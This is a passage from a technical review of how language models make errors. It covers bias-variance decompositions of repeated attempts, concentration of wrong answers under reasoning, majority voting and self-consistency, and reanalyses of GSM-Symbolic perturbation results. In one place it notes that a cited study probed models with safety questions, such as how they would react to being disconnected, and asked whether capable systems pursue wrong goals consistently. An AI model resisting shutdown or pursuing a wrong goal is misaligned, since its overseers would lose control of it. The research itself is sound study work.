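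The gaps nearly vanished on artificial problems that stated every probability, which fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that reasoning models can apply Bayes' rule to given numbers. They were largest when a claim had several linked parts and the evidence was expressed in words such as "usually". In those cases, Gemini's average gap was equivalent to the difference between 50% and 65%. When Gemini's direct and combined answers disagreed strongly, the combined answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time, which is consistent with the macro fallacy. For Haiku and DeepSeek, however, the direct answer had the smaller average error.

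Coherent answers can still be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's average distance from the true probability, measured in log-odds, was about four times the gap between its own answers, though the vague verbal evidence may explain part of this. The comparison of models is tentative because it used 90 questions and the models had different reasoning-effort settings.

Exact Bayesian prediction therefore describes most of the language models in these tests poorly. An approximate version, which holds on average over orderings, is well supported for simple sequences with plenty of data, but the evidence comes from fairly small models. The strongest evidence comes only from small transformers trained on researcher-designed tasks, where both the predictions and the internal activity match a known posterior. Potash's results show that the best current models can give nearly coherent probabilities when asked for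 them, but neither these results nor Nguyen and colleagues' show that the models infer the task in an ordinary prompt the same way.

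## Whether wrong answers scatter or repeat

If a language model's errors come from random slips in its chain of thought, repeated attempts at a question should give different wrong answers. If they come from a misunderstanding of the task or a preference for common text, the same wrong answer should recur. Repeated attempts therefore let us compare these explanations without looking inside the network. Two experiments from 2026 seem to conflict. One found that errors vary more when models reason for longer, and the other found that errors repeat more when the same model has its reasoning mode on.

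### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Statisticians divide error into bias, which stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which doesn't. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply this division to repeated attempts by one language model. They wanted to know whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving unpredictably. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

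error-incoherence = Σ over questions of variance / Σ over questions of (bias² + variance)

A value of 0 means the model makes exactly the same errors every time, and a value of 1 means its errors have no stable part.

Bias and variance have several definitions for questions with separate possible answers. The simplest to calculate uses the Brier score, which treats an answer as a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for all the others. The average list over many attempts is the answer distribution. If s is the probability of the correct answer and p(a) the probability of answer a, then

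bias² = (1 − s)² + Σ over wrong answers a of p(a)²

variance = 1 − Σ over all answers a of p(a)²

Bias² is the squared distance between the answer distribution and the correct list. Variance is the average squared distance between a single attempt and the answer distribution. Their sum is 2(1 − s), so it depends only on the success rate s.

The table applies these formulas to the concentrated and scattered questions used earlier to explain majority voting. Both have a success rate of 20%. On the concentrated question, one wrong answer has a probability of 50% and three others have 10% each, while on the scattered question eight wrong answers have 10% each.

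| | Concentrated errors | Scattered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Variance | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Total error | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.43 | 0.55 |

Error-incoherence is higher when errors are scattered, but it doesn't measure how much of the error voting can remove. With enough attempts, voting always gets the scattered question right, although 45% of the error on that question counts as bias. It always gets the concentrated question wrong, although 43% of the error counts as variance. A third definition matches voting better, because it sets the bias to 1 if the most common answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. But bias and variance under this definition don't simply add up across questions, so Hägele and colleagues don't use it to calculate error-incoherence.

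Their main results use Kullback–Leibler divergence:

average log loss = KL(correct answer ‖ f̄) + average of KL(f̄ ‖ f)

Here f is the list of probabilities from one attempt, and f̄ is the geometric mean of these lists, rescaled to add up to 1. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. The researchers asked the commercial models to state a probability for every option instead of choosing one. An attempt that gives the correct option a probability of zero would have an infinite loss, so they added 10⁻¹² to each probability. Such an attempt still has a loss of about 28 natural-log units, so a few overconfident attempts could dominate the total. The Brier score for an attempt is at most 2, and the researchers report the same overall pattern using it.

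### Reasoning length and model size

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 models, generally with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options), SWE-bench (repairing faults in real software) and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. On SWE-bench, they recorded which of a program's tests the repaired code passed and compared that result with a perfect one, in which every test passes. Open-ended safety questions have no correct answer, so for those they measured only how much the replies varied.

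For GPQA and MMLU, the 30 attempts used ten different sets of in-context examples, with three attempts per set. The variance therefore includes the effects of both changing the examples and sampling repeatedly. On the Bayesian view, some of this variance could come from differences in what the examples indicate about the task.

The researchers divided the questions into equal-sized groups by the average length of the model's reasoning. Error-incoherence was higher in groups with longer reasoning, for every model and task. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length, even though the larger ones were more accurate.

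Models reason for longer on harder questions, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. The researchers therefore also split the attempts at each GPQA question at that question's median reasoning length. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but about the same average accuracy. Splitting SWE-bench attempts by number of actions gave a similar result.

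This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that length causes the variation. A model may write a long chain because it took an unusual approach or is trying to recover from a mistake. When the researchers instead gave the models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly, except for Sonnet 4. Chains that happen to be long therefore differ from chains that are long because of a larger budget.

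For Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions fell as model size increased. On the hardest questions it stayed constant or rose, but this trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors in every difficulty group, and on the hardest questions bias fell faster with size than variance did.

A similar pattern appeared in small transformers that the researchers trained to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Error-incoherence rose as the networks took more steps, as expected if noise builds up. Increasing the networks' size reduced bias much faster than variance, so the larger networks moved towards the right point but still deviated from the optimiser's exact path.

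With 320 attempts by o4-mini at each GPQA question, the variance of an average over E attempts fell in proportion to 1/E, as theory predicts, while the bias did not change.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Reasoning models usually differ from other models in their training data, size and design, so a difference in their errors might have nothing to do with reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which have a reasoning mode that users can turn on or off without changing the weights. Each model attempted 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times in each mode. The full study contains 74,944 attempts by eight models, and half of the attempts come from the two Qwen3 models.

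The table shows the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same question are identical. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options per question.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
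| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.133. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability of ten increases would be about one in a thousand. The comparisons are not fully independent, because they involve only two models, which answered the same problems. Many of the individual differences are also uncertain.

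Reasoning makes a model more accurate, so the problems it still gets wrong are a different and probably harder set. On MATH-500, for example, Qwen3-8B gave at least two wrong answers to 117 problems with reasoning off but to only 25 with reasoning on. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems that had at least two wrong answers in both modes. The index rose in all nine cases that had enough of these problems, with a median increase of 0.124. The tenth case, Qwen3-32B on AMC, had only seven, too few to include, but it had shown the largest increase in the full comparison.

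The paper also reports that reasoning reduced the number of different answers to open-ended mathematics problems to 43–65% of the number without reasoning. This is weaker evidence, because a model that makes fewer errors will produce fewer different wrong answers even if its errors are just as scattered.

More concentrated errors should make majority voting less useful, but reasoning also leaves fewer questions on which the wrong answers matter. When most attempts are correct, the vote is correct however the errors are distributed. The share of problems with fewer than half of the attempts correct was 37% with reasoning off and 14% with it on, or 2.7 times smaller. (These shares include problems with no correct attempt, which voting can't solve anyway.)

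Concentrated errors therefore seem to make voting only slightly less effective overall. On MATH-500, voting among eight attempts raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for the four reasoning models in the study and by 3.5 points for the other four. But the reasoning models had less room to improve, and voting eliminated about a quarter of the errors in both groups. On problems where only a minority of attempts were correct, voting found the right answer 9.8% of the time for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. More concentrated errors in the reasoning models would produce a difference in this direction, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

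### Why both results can hold

Error-incoherence and the collision index measure different things. For a single question, the Brier formulas above give

error-incoherence = (1 + s − (1 − s) × collision index) / 2

Error-incoherence falls when wrong answers repeat more often but rises when the success rate s increases, so it can rise together with the collision index. Suppose that reasoning corrects the three less common errors on the concentrated question but leaves the wrong answer that has a probability of 50%. The success rate then rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the collision index rises from 0.44 to 1 because only one wrong answer is left. Error-incoherence also rises, from 0.43 to 0.50.

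This kind of change may explain Althoubi's result. If reasoning mostly removes occasional slips, the remaining errors will tend to have a stable cause. The experiment did not test this explanation.

The definitions don't explain all of the difference between the studies. Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half, and average accuracy was about the same in both. When success rates are equal, error-incoherence can be higher under the formula only if the wrong answers are more scattered. So wrong answers probably vary more after longer chains, at least under the Brier definition.

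That finding comes from comparing longer with shorter chains from a model that is already reasoning, whereas Althoubi compares a model that is reasoning with one that isn't. Switching reasoning on could concentrate the errors overall, even if the longest chains give the most varied answers. An experiment by Ghosal and colleagues, which Althoubi discusses, is consistent with this. Their reasoning models normally gave very similar answers from one attempt to the next, but the answers became more varied and less accurate when the researchers forced the models to continue past the point where they would have stopped.

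### Errors that appear in every attempt

Some wrong answers hardly vary. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer at temperature zero that has the same meaning as all 15 further answers sampled at temperature 0.5. They counted these errors in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions.

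As the models got larger, errors that varied between attempts became much less common, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of all errors, which agrees with Hägele and colleagues' result for easy questions. Some of these errors may come from mistakes in the answer key, since a better model would answer those questions correctly and be marked wrong every time.

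Self-consistent errors are hard to detect by comparing answers. Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning of the answers varies, and scored it by the probability that it is higher for a wrong answer than for a correct one. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the score was 0.88 for errors that varied and 0.46 for self-consistent errors, where guessing would give 0.5. The second score is low almost by definition, because the researchers had selected errors that did not vary.

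A small classifier trained on the model's internal activity provides a more informative test because it doesn't depend on agreement between answers. Its score also fell, from 0.92 to 0.79 for self-consistent errors. Adding the internal activity of a second language model as it read the same answer raised that score to 0.87. The second model helps because the two models often make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

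This study used models that are now old and questions that mostly test factual knowledge. If a model has learned a wrong fact, or has never learned the right one and tends to give a common alternative, its answer will probably stay the same across attempts.

### Wrong consensus from independent draws

If a model assigns a wrong answer a probability of 90%, 50 independent attempts will give that answer 45 times on average. Such agreement therefore doesn't require any connection between the attempts. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, measured how much of the agreement on wrong answers independent draws can explain.

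Some of their data came from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), which analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected for a graduate course. Each participant ran models from the GPT-4.1 family 50 times per question on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, or on AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Several participants often ran the same question, but each wrote their own prompts.

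For each set of 50 attempts, Zhang and colleagues estimated the success rate and the relative popularity of the wrong answers from other participants' attempts at the same question. They then simulated independent draws with those probabilities. Among sets in which a wrong answer won the vote, they calculated

coverage = average vote share of the winner in the simulation / average vote share of the winner in the real data

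Coverage is the average share of simulated votes for a wrong winner divided by the average share of real votes. For example, if the shares were 68% and 80%, coverage would be 0.85. For the GPT-4.1 models, coverage was between 0.81 and 0.93 on GPQA Diamond and between 0.59 and 0.78 on AIME. When the simulation treated all the wrong answers to a question as equally likely, coverage was only 0.34 to 0.55. Stable preferences for particular wrong answers therefore explain much of the agreement.

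The unexplained part of the gap doesn't require a connection between attempts either. Participants used different prompts, and the most likely wrong answer could differ from prompt to prompt. Pooling other participants' attempts would then understate how strongly the model favored particular wrong answers under any one prompt. A simulation in which the favored answers varied between sets of attempts more than accounted for the gap.

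Zhang and colleagues also ran five open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families under fixed conditions, with four sets of 32 attempts per question. Coverage was close to 1 for every model on both benchmarks. This is good evidence for treating attempts as draws from a fixed answer distribution. However, these runs differed from the GPT-4.1 runs in both the model family and the way of collecting answers, so it is unclear which of them explains the different results. The result also doesn't explain why a model gives one wrong answer more often than others.

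The position of the options is one possible cause of repeated answers. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions and ran each order 50 times. GPT-4.1 mini's most frequent answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1. The models could therefore have repeated answers in the original order partly because they were biased towards or against certain letters.

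### Early commitment within a chain

A chain of thought may settle on a wrong answer early or remain uncertain until the end. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in the probabilities of individual tokens in *How Language Models Fail*. They measured the model's uncertainty in one attempt per question, both over the first 128 to 2,048 tokens and over the whole chain. They trained a simple classifier to predict from these measurements whether the answer was wrong.

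Committed failure means that an early part of the chain predicted failure better than the whole chain did. Persistent uncertainty means that the whole chain predicted it best. Of 23 combinations of model and test questions, 14 showed committed failure and 9 showed persistent uncertainty.

The paper reports that its predictions held in 20 of the 23 cases, but this count overstates the support for them, because the 14 cases of committed failure were bound to agree. The researchers identified a case as committed failure when an early part of the chain did better than the whole, which is also what they predicted for those cases. The advantage of the early part was also small, averaging 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers had chosen the best of several lengths in each case.

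Thoria and colleagues argue that a model with committed failures will repeat its wrong answers, so agreement between attempts won't reveal them. They examined repeated attempts for only three models, with 15 per GPQA question. For all three, agreement predicted failure much better than uncertainty within a single chain did, with scores of about 0.78 for agreement and 0.42 for uncertainty. One of the three was Gemma 4 31B, which they had classified as committed, so by their argument agreement should have worked badly for it. Combining the two signals improved the scores by 0.026 to 0.045, but none of these gains was statistically clear.

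A model can also commit to different answers in different chains. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled 64 chains from Qwen2.5-7B for each GPQA Diamond question and recorded the probabilities of the option letters when the model gave its answer. Even in chains that disagreed with the most common answer, the chosen letter was typically at least 700 million times as probable as the next most probable letter, so nearly all the variation arose earlier in the chain. Similarly, in the pen question, the model's choice between two chains of reasoning determined most of its answers.

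### Agreement as evidence of correctness

How well agreement between attempts indicates correctness depends on how often a model's most common answers are right. In Ding's data, agreement correlated positively with the correctness of the most common answer in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. The table shows the results for GPQA Diamond.

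| Model and prompt | Cases with at least 80% agreement | Majority answer wrong in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain-of-thought prompt | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 gave the same answer more consistently than the smaller mini model but was no more accurate. On the same questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer made up 89% of its answers on average and was right 48% of the time, compared with 82% and 52% for mini. A chain-of-thought prompt made mini's high-agreement answers more likely to be correct but did not make high agreement more common.

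Ding doesn't know which versions of the models the participants used, but in a smaller test with recorded versions, GPT-4.1's answers again agreed more often without being more accurate. The main experiment included no reasoning models. In an exploratory test of newer Claude models on 48 of the questions, high-agreement answers were wrong 20% of the time for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7, even though Opus's answers were more consistent. So the same level of agreement can come with different error rates in different models.

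Bahuguna found that agreement was even less reliable in two small, older models. Where agreement was highest, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama 3 8B. Llama's accuracy was higher where its agreement was lowest. Bahuguna does not explain this failure. Althoubi proposes that reasoning causes such failures by concentrating errors, but this can't be the whole explanation, since neither of these models had a reasoning mode.

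Bahuguna's main result is that a vote among 64 attempts was less accurate than a single attempt on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Yet voting slightly increased average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. To see how this is possible, suppose a model has success rates of 20%, 20% and 55% on three questions, and a wrong answer is the most common on the first two. Voting lowers the first two rates to zero and raises the third to 100%, so accuracy falls on two of the three questions while the average rises from 32% to 33%.

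The high percentages mostly reflect the difficulty of the questions. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63% of them, and voting lowers accuracy on any question where the most common answer is wrong but the model occasionally gives the right one. The count also includes very small losses, such as a fall from 1% to zero.

Agreement is more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation on Ding's data, stopping once a consensus emerged used 60% fewer attempts with no increase in errors. This works even when agreement is a weak sign of correctness, because further attempts rarely change a clear winner. Giving more weight to confident attempts doesn't fix stable errors. Althoubi tested several ways of doing this in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none was significantly better than an ordinary vote.

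Agreement between different models can also mislead. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got the same 15 questions wrong in Ding's exploratory test, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as expected by chance. This is compatible with the small overlap that Tan and colleagues found, because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, each with just three wrong options, whereas Tan and colleagues also included questions that the second model answered correctly. A second model can therefore expose many of the first one's stable errors, but when the two agree on a hard question, both may still be wrong.

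## Whether rewording or renumbering a question changes accuracy

Researchers can tell some causes of error apart by changing a question without changing its logic. For example, the pen question could become "What do 84 rulers cost at 7 for £13?" The solution is still one division and one multiplication, but the four views imply different effects on accuracy.

On the Bayesian view, a new name or number gives almost no evidence about the task, so accuracy should hardly change. A paraphrase can shift the posterior, but Tong and colleagues proved that this effect fades for an ideal Bayesian once the prompt has enough clear examples. On the text-frequency view, accuracy should fall when a change makes the question or its answer rarer in text, and wrong answers should tend towards the answer to the familiar version, such as £8 for a renumbered pen question. If errors build up along the chain of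 thought, changing names should make no difference, but accuracy should fall with larger numbers and rise with smaller ones, because each extra digit is another opportunity for a slip.

The fixed-distribution view does not predict that rewording or renumbering a question will change accuracy, but it provides a baseline, because scores on two sets of questions would differ by chance even if the success rate stayed the same.

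### The GSM-Symbolic experiment

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. Each variable had a permitted range, and conditions such as divisibility kept the answers to whole numbers. They generated 50 versions from each template, making 50 test sets that each had one version of every question. They tested 25 models with eight worked examples in each prompt. They set the temperature to zero for all models except OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, which didn't let users control it.

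Scores varied considerably from set to set. The gap between the best and worst sets was about 15 percentage points for Phi-3.5-mini and more than 12 for Gemma2-9B. Most models did better on the original questions than on the new versions. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Model | Original questions | New versions (average) | Standard deviation across sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 3.6 |
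| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 3.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 1.8 |

When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names in GSM8K questions, the models' scores stayed close to those on the original questions. Changing only the numbers lowered the scores more and made them vary more. The researchers suggested that some GSM8K questions had leaked into the training data. They also inferred that the models match questions to similar ones from training instead of reasoning formally.

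The difference in accuracy between changing names and changing numbers doesn't establish whether a model is recalling solutions. New numbers would mislead a model that recalls the solution to the original question, but they also change the arithmetic, which could also affect accuracy.

### How much variation chance would produce

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov disputed this interpretation in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2024). They began with a model that answers each question correctly with the same probability p, independently of the others. The number of correct answers to N questions then has a variance of

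N × p × (1 − p)

For Phi-3.5-mini on the new versions, p is 0.821, so the standard deviation of a score out of 100 should be √(100 × 0.821 × 0.179), or 3.8 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported 3.4. The best and worst of 50 such scores would typically differ by about 17 points, and the observed difference was 15. A fixed success rate would therefore produce at least as much variation as the experiment found.

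Mirzadeh and colleagues also reported that the spread increased when they made the questions longer, and took this as a sign that matching patterns had become harder. But the formula predicts an increase anyway, because p(1 − p) grows as accuracy falls towards 50%. For Phi-3.5-mini, it gives a standard deviation of 3.3 points when the questions have one clause fewer and 5.0 when they have two more. The reported values were 2.0 and 6.3, so the formula explains the direction of the change but not its full size.

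At temperature zero, sampling adds no randomness, so the "chance" variation in scores came only from the changes in names and numbers. The binomial calculation therefore doesn't show that the models are insensitive to those changes. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied similarly that anyone who understands a question should get every version right, and anyone who doesn't should get every version wrong. For example, a pupil who can answer all ten primary-school questions in a test but none of the ten secondary-school ones would score 50% on every version.

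The published figures allow a rough comparison of these two pictures. If p_t is a model's success rate across the versions of template t, and scores are fractions between 0 and 1, then

N × (standard deviation across sets)² = average over templates of p_t × (1 − p_t)

Dividing this by p(1 − p) gives the share of the variance in correctness that lies between versions of the same question. The share would be 0% for the ideal reasoner that Mirzadeh and colleagues describe, and 100% if every template were equally hard. The reported standard deviations imply 46% for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, 52% for Phi-2, 54% for Gemma2-9B, 72% for GPT-4o and 78% for Phi-3.5-mini. Each share has a standard error of about a fifth of its value because there are only 50 sets.

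These models were therefore sensitive to names and numbers, which gives some support to Mirzadeh and colleagues. But the cause is unclear, because an arithmetic slip in one version raises the share just as much as a failure to recognise an unfamiliar version does.

To test whether models average lower on new versions, Mirzadeh and colleagues used a t-test that treats the score on the original questions as exact, although it comes from only 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini got 88 of them right, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%. This interval includes its average of 82.1% on the new versions. The ICLR Blogposts analysis used Fisher's exact test, which allows for uncertainty in both scores. In that test, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions (Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 and Phi-2), and Llama 3 8B did significantly better.

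Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov also looked for a general trend across seven models, chosen to be as unrelated as possible. They found weak evidence of a drop in accuracy, with p = 0.047 for the largest models in each family and p = 0.078 for the smallest. Even unrelated models don't provide independent evidence, because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, every model's accuracy would tend to drop.

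### A reanalysis of 20 open models

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment with 20 of the open-weight models. They analysed the results with a mixed-effects model, which combines an effect shared by all questions with random differences between questions:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × (new version) + u_t

The variable "new version" is 1 for a generated question and 0 for an original one, and u_t is the random effect of template t. u_t accounts for how easy a question is across all its versions, so β₁ measures the change from original to new versions of the same question. Answers to versions of the same question aren't independent, so the researchers estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole templates 2,000 times.

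The difference in accuracy was significant for 8 of the 20 models. After a correction for testing 20 models at once, it remained significant only for Phi-2, whose accuracy fell from 60.0% to 39.7%.

The other models may also have been affected. In the rerun, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, and the average change across all 20 was a drop of 5.3 percentage points. With only 100 original questions, a test on a single model will often miss a drop of that size. The results are good evidence against a large drop in most models, but they are compatible with a small drop in nearly all of them.

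The rerun also casts doubt on two of the four differences in the ICLR Blogposts analysis. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported the same mean and standard deviation on the new versions for Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version, although the two models scored 50% and 33% on the original questions. They also reported identical figures for the two versions of Llama 3 8B. These matches are probably copying errors. When Długosz and colleagues tested Gemma-7B, its accuracy hardly changed (48.0% and 47.7%), and Llama 3 8B did worse on the new versions instead of better.

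### Larger numbers

The new versions may also be harder because they contain larger numbers. One GSM8K question describes a child with 62 toys and asks how many are bouncy balls. The answer is 14. The template for this question allows totals from 100 to 500 and answers from 85 to 200, so it cannot generate the original.

To estimate this effect, the ICLR Blogposts analysis measured how often two models got simple additions right and related their accuracy to the number of digits and carries. For Phi-3.5-mini, the fitted equation predicts that all three calculations in the toy question will be right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original ones, but 82.1% with the template's numbers. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's total drop of 5.9 points. But for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points. These estimates come from a single template,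 which may not be typical.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered and rejected this explanation, because the models could calculate accurately with numbers of this size. Of the equations that Gemma2-9B wrote in its solutions, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. But if a solution contains four equations and all of them have to be right, these rates imply that 95.7% of solutions would be free of arithmetic errors on GSM8K and 93.4% on the new versions. That would account for 2.3 points of the model's 7.9-point drop, so arithmetic slips probably explain some of it but not most.

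Długosz and colleagues compared the integers in all the questions and confirmed that the new versions tend to have larger ones. At the point where the two distributions differ most, the gap between their cumulative shares is 12 percentage points. The researchers then measured the size of the numbers in each question by

γ = Σ over integers n in the question of log₁₀(n)

This counts only numbers written in digits. γ is 1.4 for the original pen question, which has 12 and 2 in digits, and 3.9 for the version with 84, 7 and 13.

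For the eight models with a significant drop in accuracy, the researchers added a term, γ, to the mixed-effects model to account for larger numbers. Larger numbers significantly reduced the accuracy of four of the eight, and the difference between original and new versions was no longer significant for four. A difference can lose significance even when the effect shrinks only a little. The odds ratio, e^β₁, compares the odds of a correct answer on new versions with the odds on the originals. Accounting for larger numbers raised it from 0.33 to 0.59 for Phi-3.5-mini, which is more than half of the way to no effect on the log-odds scale. For Gemma-2B, it rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, and the p-value rose from 0.03 to 0.08.

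Larger numbers therefore explain much of the drop in some models and little in others. The only explanation Długosz and colleagues found for the drop in Gemma2-9B and Mathstral (a model trained for mathematics) was that the models repeat patterns learned in training.

### Changes to the prompt's format

All these results came from using the same eight worked examples, which are standard for GSM8K. Długosz and colleagues then rewrote the solutions in these examples in four formats. One reworded them, another divided them into sections headed "Given", "To find" and "Solution", and the other two wrote each solution as a short Python function, so that the computer did the arithmetic. The table shows accuracy on the original questions followed by accuracy on the new versions, in percent.

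| Format of the examples | Phi-2 | Phi-3.5-mini | Gemma2-9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0, 39.7 | 87.0, 79.4 | 69.0, 61.1 | 55.0, 47.4 |
| Reworded | 45.0, 37.0 | 73.0, 72.8 | 67.0, 61.5 | 21.0, 16.6 |
| Sections with headings | 63.0, 46.0 | 77.0, 76.2 | 72.0, 71.2 | 16.0, 13.2 |
| Python function | 63.0, 66.6 | 81.0, 76.6 | 68.0, 65.8 | 48.0, 55.1 |
| Python function with sections | 66.0, 63.8 | 83.0, 80.1 | 68.0, 67.9 | 49.0, 49.9 |

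Phi-2's drop in accuracy on new versions disappeared when it wrote code, which suggests that arithmetic was its main problem. With the standard format, however, controlling for larger numbers raised its odds ratio only from 0.23 to 0.31. The measure γ, which ignores the type of operation, may miss much of what makes a calculation hard, or writing code may help Phi-2 in some other way.

With the reworded examples, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell by 14 points on the original questions and by 7 on the new versions, which closed the gap between them. We would expect this if the model had learned the original questions together with the standard format, but the evidence is only suggestive because the 14-point figure comes from 100 questions.

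Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the original questions fell from 55% to 21% when Długosz and colleagues reworded the examples, and to 16% when they added headings. Many of its answers were empty. They suggest that the model could not follow an unfamiliar format and solve the problem at the same time. The model tested was a base model with no training in following instructions, so a simpler possibility is that the new layout made it more likely to end the text right after the question. In either case, the low score is weak evidence that it could not have solved the problems.

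These effects are much larger than those of changing names and numbers. Eight worked examples make the task clear, so under the Bayesian view these effects would have to count as pretraining error.

### Token bias and the direction of a change

A drop in accuracy has many possible causes, so it is more informative to predict which changes will lower accuracy and which will raise it. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) say that a model has token bias if a researcher can predict which way its answers will shift when a problem's wording is changed systematically but its logic stays the same.

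Their test uses pairs of questions, each consisting of an original and a changed version. Let n₁₂ be the number of pairs where the model gets only the original right, and n₂₁ the number where it gets only the changed version right. If random slips are the only source of error, both outcomes should be equally common. Pairs with the same result for both versions provide no evidence of a shift. The test statistic is

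z = (n₂₁ − n₁₂) / √(n₂₁ + n₁₂)

Suppose a researcher predicts that a change will lower accuracy and finds n₁₂ = 18 and n₂₁ = 6. Then z is −2.4. If both outcomes were equally likely, 6 or fewer of the 24 pairs would favour the changed version only about 1% of the time. (These counts are invented.)

Many of the problems involve the conjunction fallacy, which psychologists illustrate with a description of a woman called Linda. After reading that Linda is outspoken and cares about social justice, most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Jiang and colleagues predicted the effects of several changes to such problems and to other well-known puzzles.

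| Change | Predicted effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Linda" becomes "Bob" in the prompt's worked example | Lower |
| "Taylor Swift" becomes "Lauren" in a conjunction problem | Higher |
| A detail that fits the person's description becomes an unrelated one | Higher |
| "Horses" become "bunnies" in a well-known puzzle about racing 25 horses | Lower |
| "All" and "some" become other words with the same meaning in a logical argument | Lower |

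The predicted increases in accuracy are the most useful for telling the explanations apart. Harder questions or added noise could explain why a model does worse with bunnies than with horses, but not why it does better with Lauren than with Taylor Swift. If the predicted increases and decreases both occur, what the model has learned about particular words must be affecting its answers.

A significant result doesn't show that a model never reasons. The model could reason correctly about most problems and rely on familiar words for the rest. The test also doesn't distinguish the text-frequency view from the Bayesian one, because the name "Linda" could raise the probability that the task is to spot a fallacy.

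GPT-4 and Claude solved the original horse puzzle significantly more often than versions that changed the animals, or both the animals and the numbers. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the models they tested depended heavily on superficial patterns. The versions with new numbers are weaker evidence for this, because a puzzle about 36 animals in races of six may be harder than one about 25 in races of five. The puzzle as printed in the paper is also unclear, because it asks for the fastest three horses in one sentence and the top five in another.

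### Graded changes and newer models

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, created 4,473 altered versions of the 100 original questions from GSM-Symbolic and tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the small open-weight model Phi-4-mini on them. Three of the seven kinds of change (paraphrases, spelling errors and layout changes) affected only the surface of a question. Each had five levels of severity, based on how much of the text changed. Automatic checks made sure that the numbers and the correct answer stayed the same.

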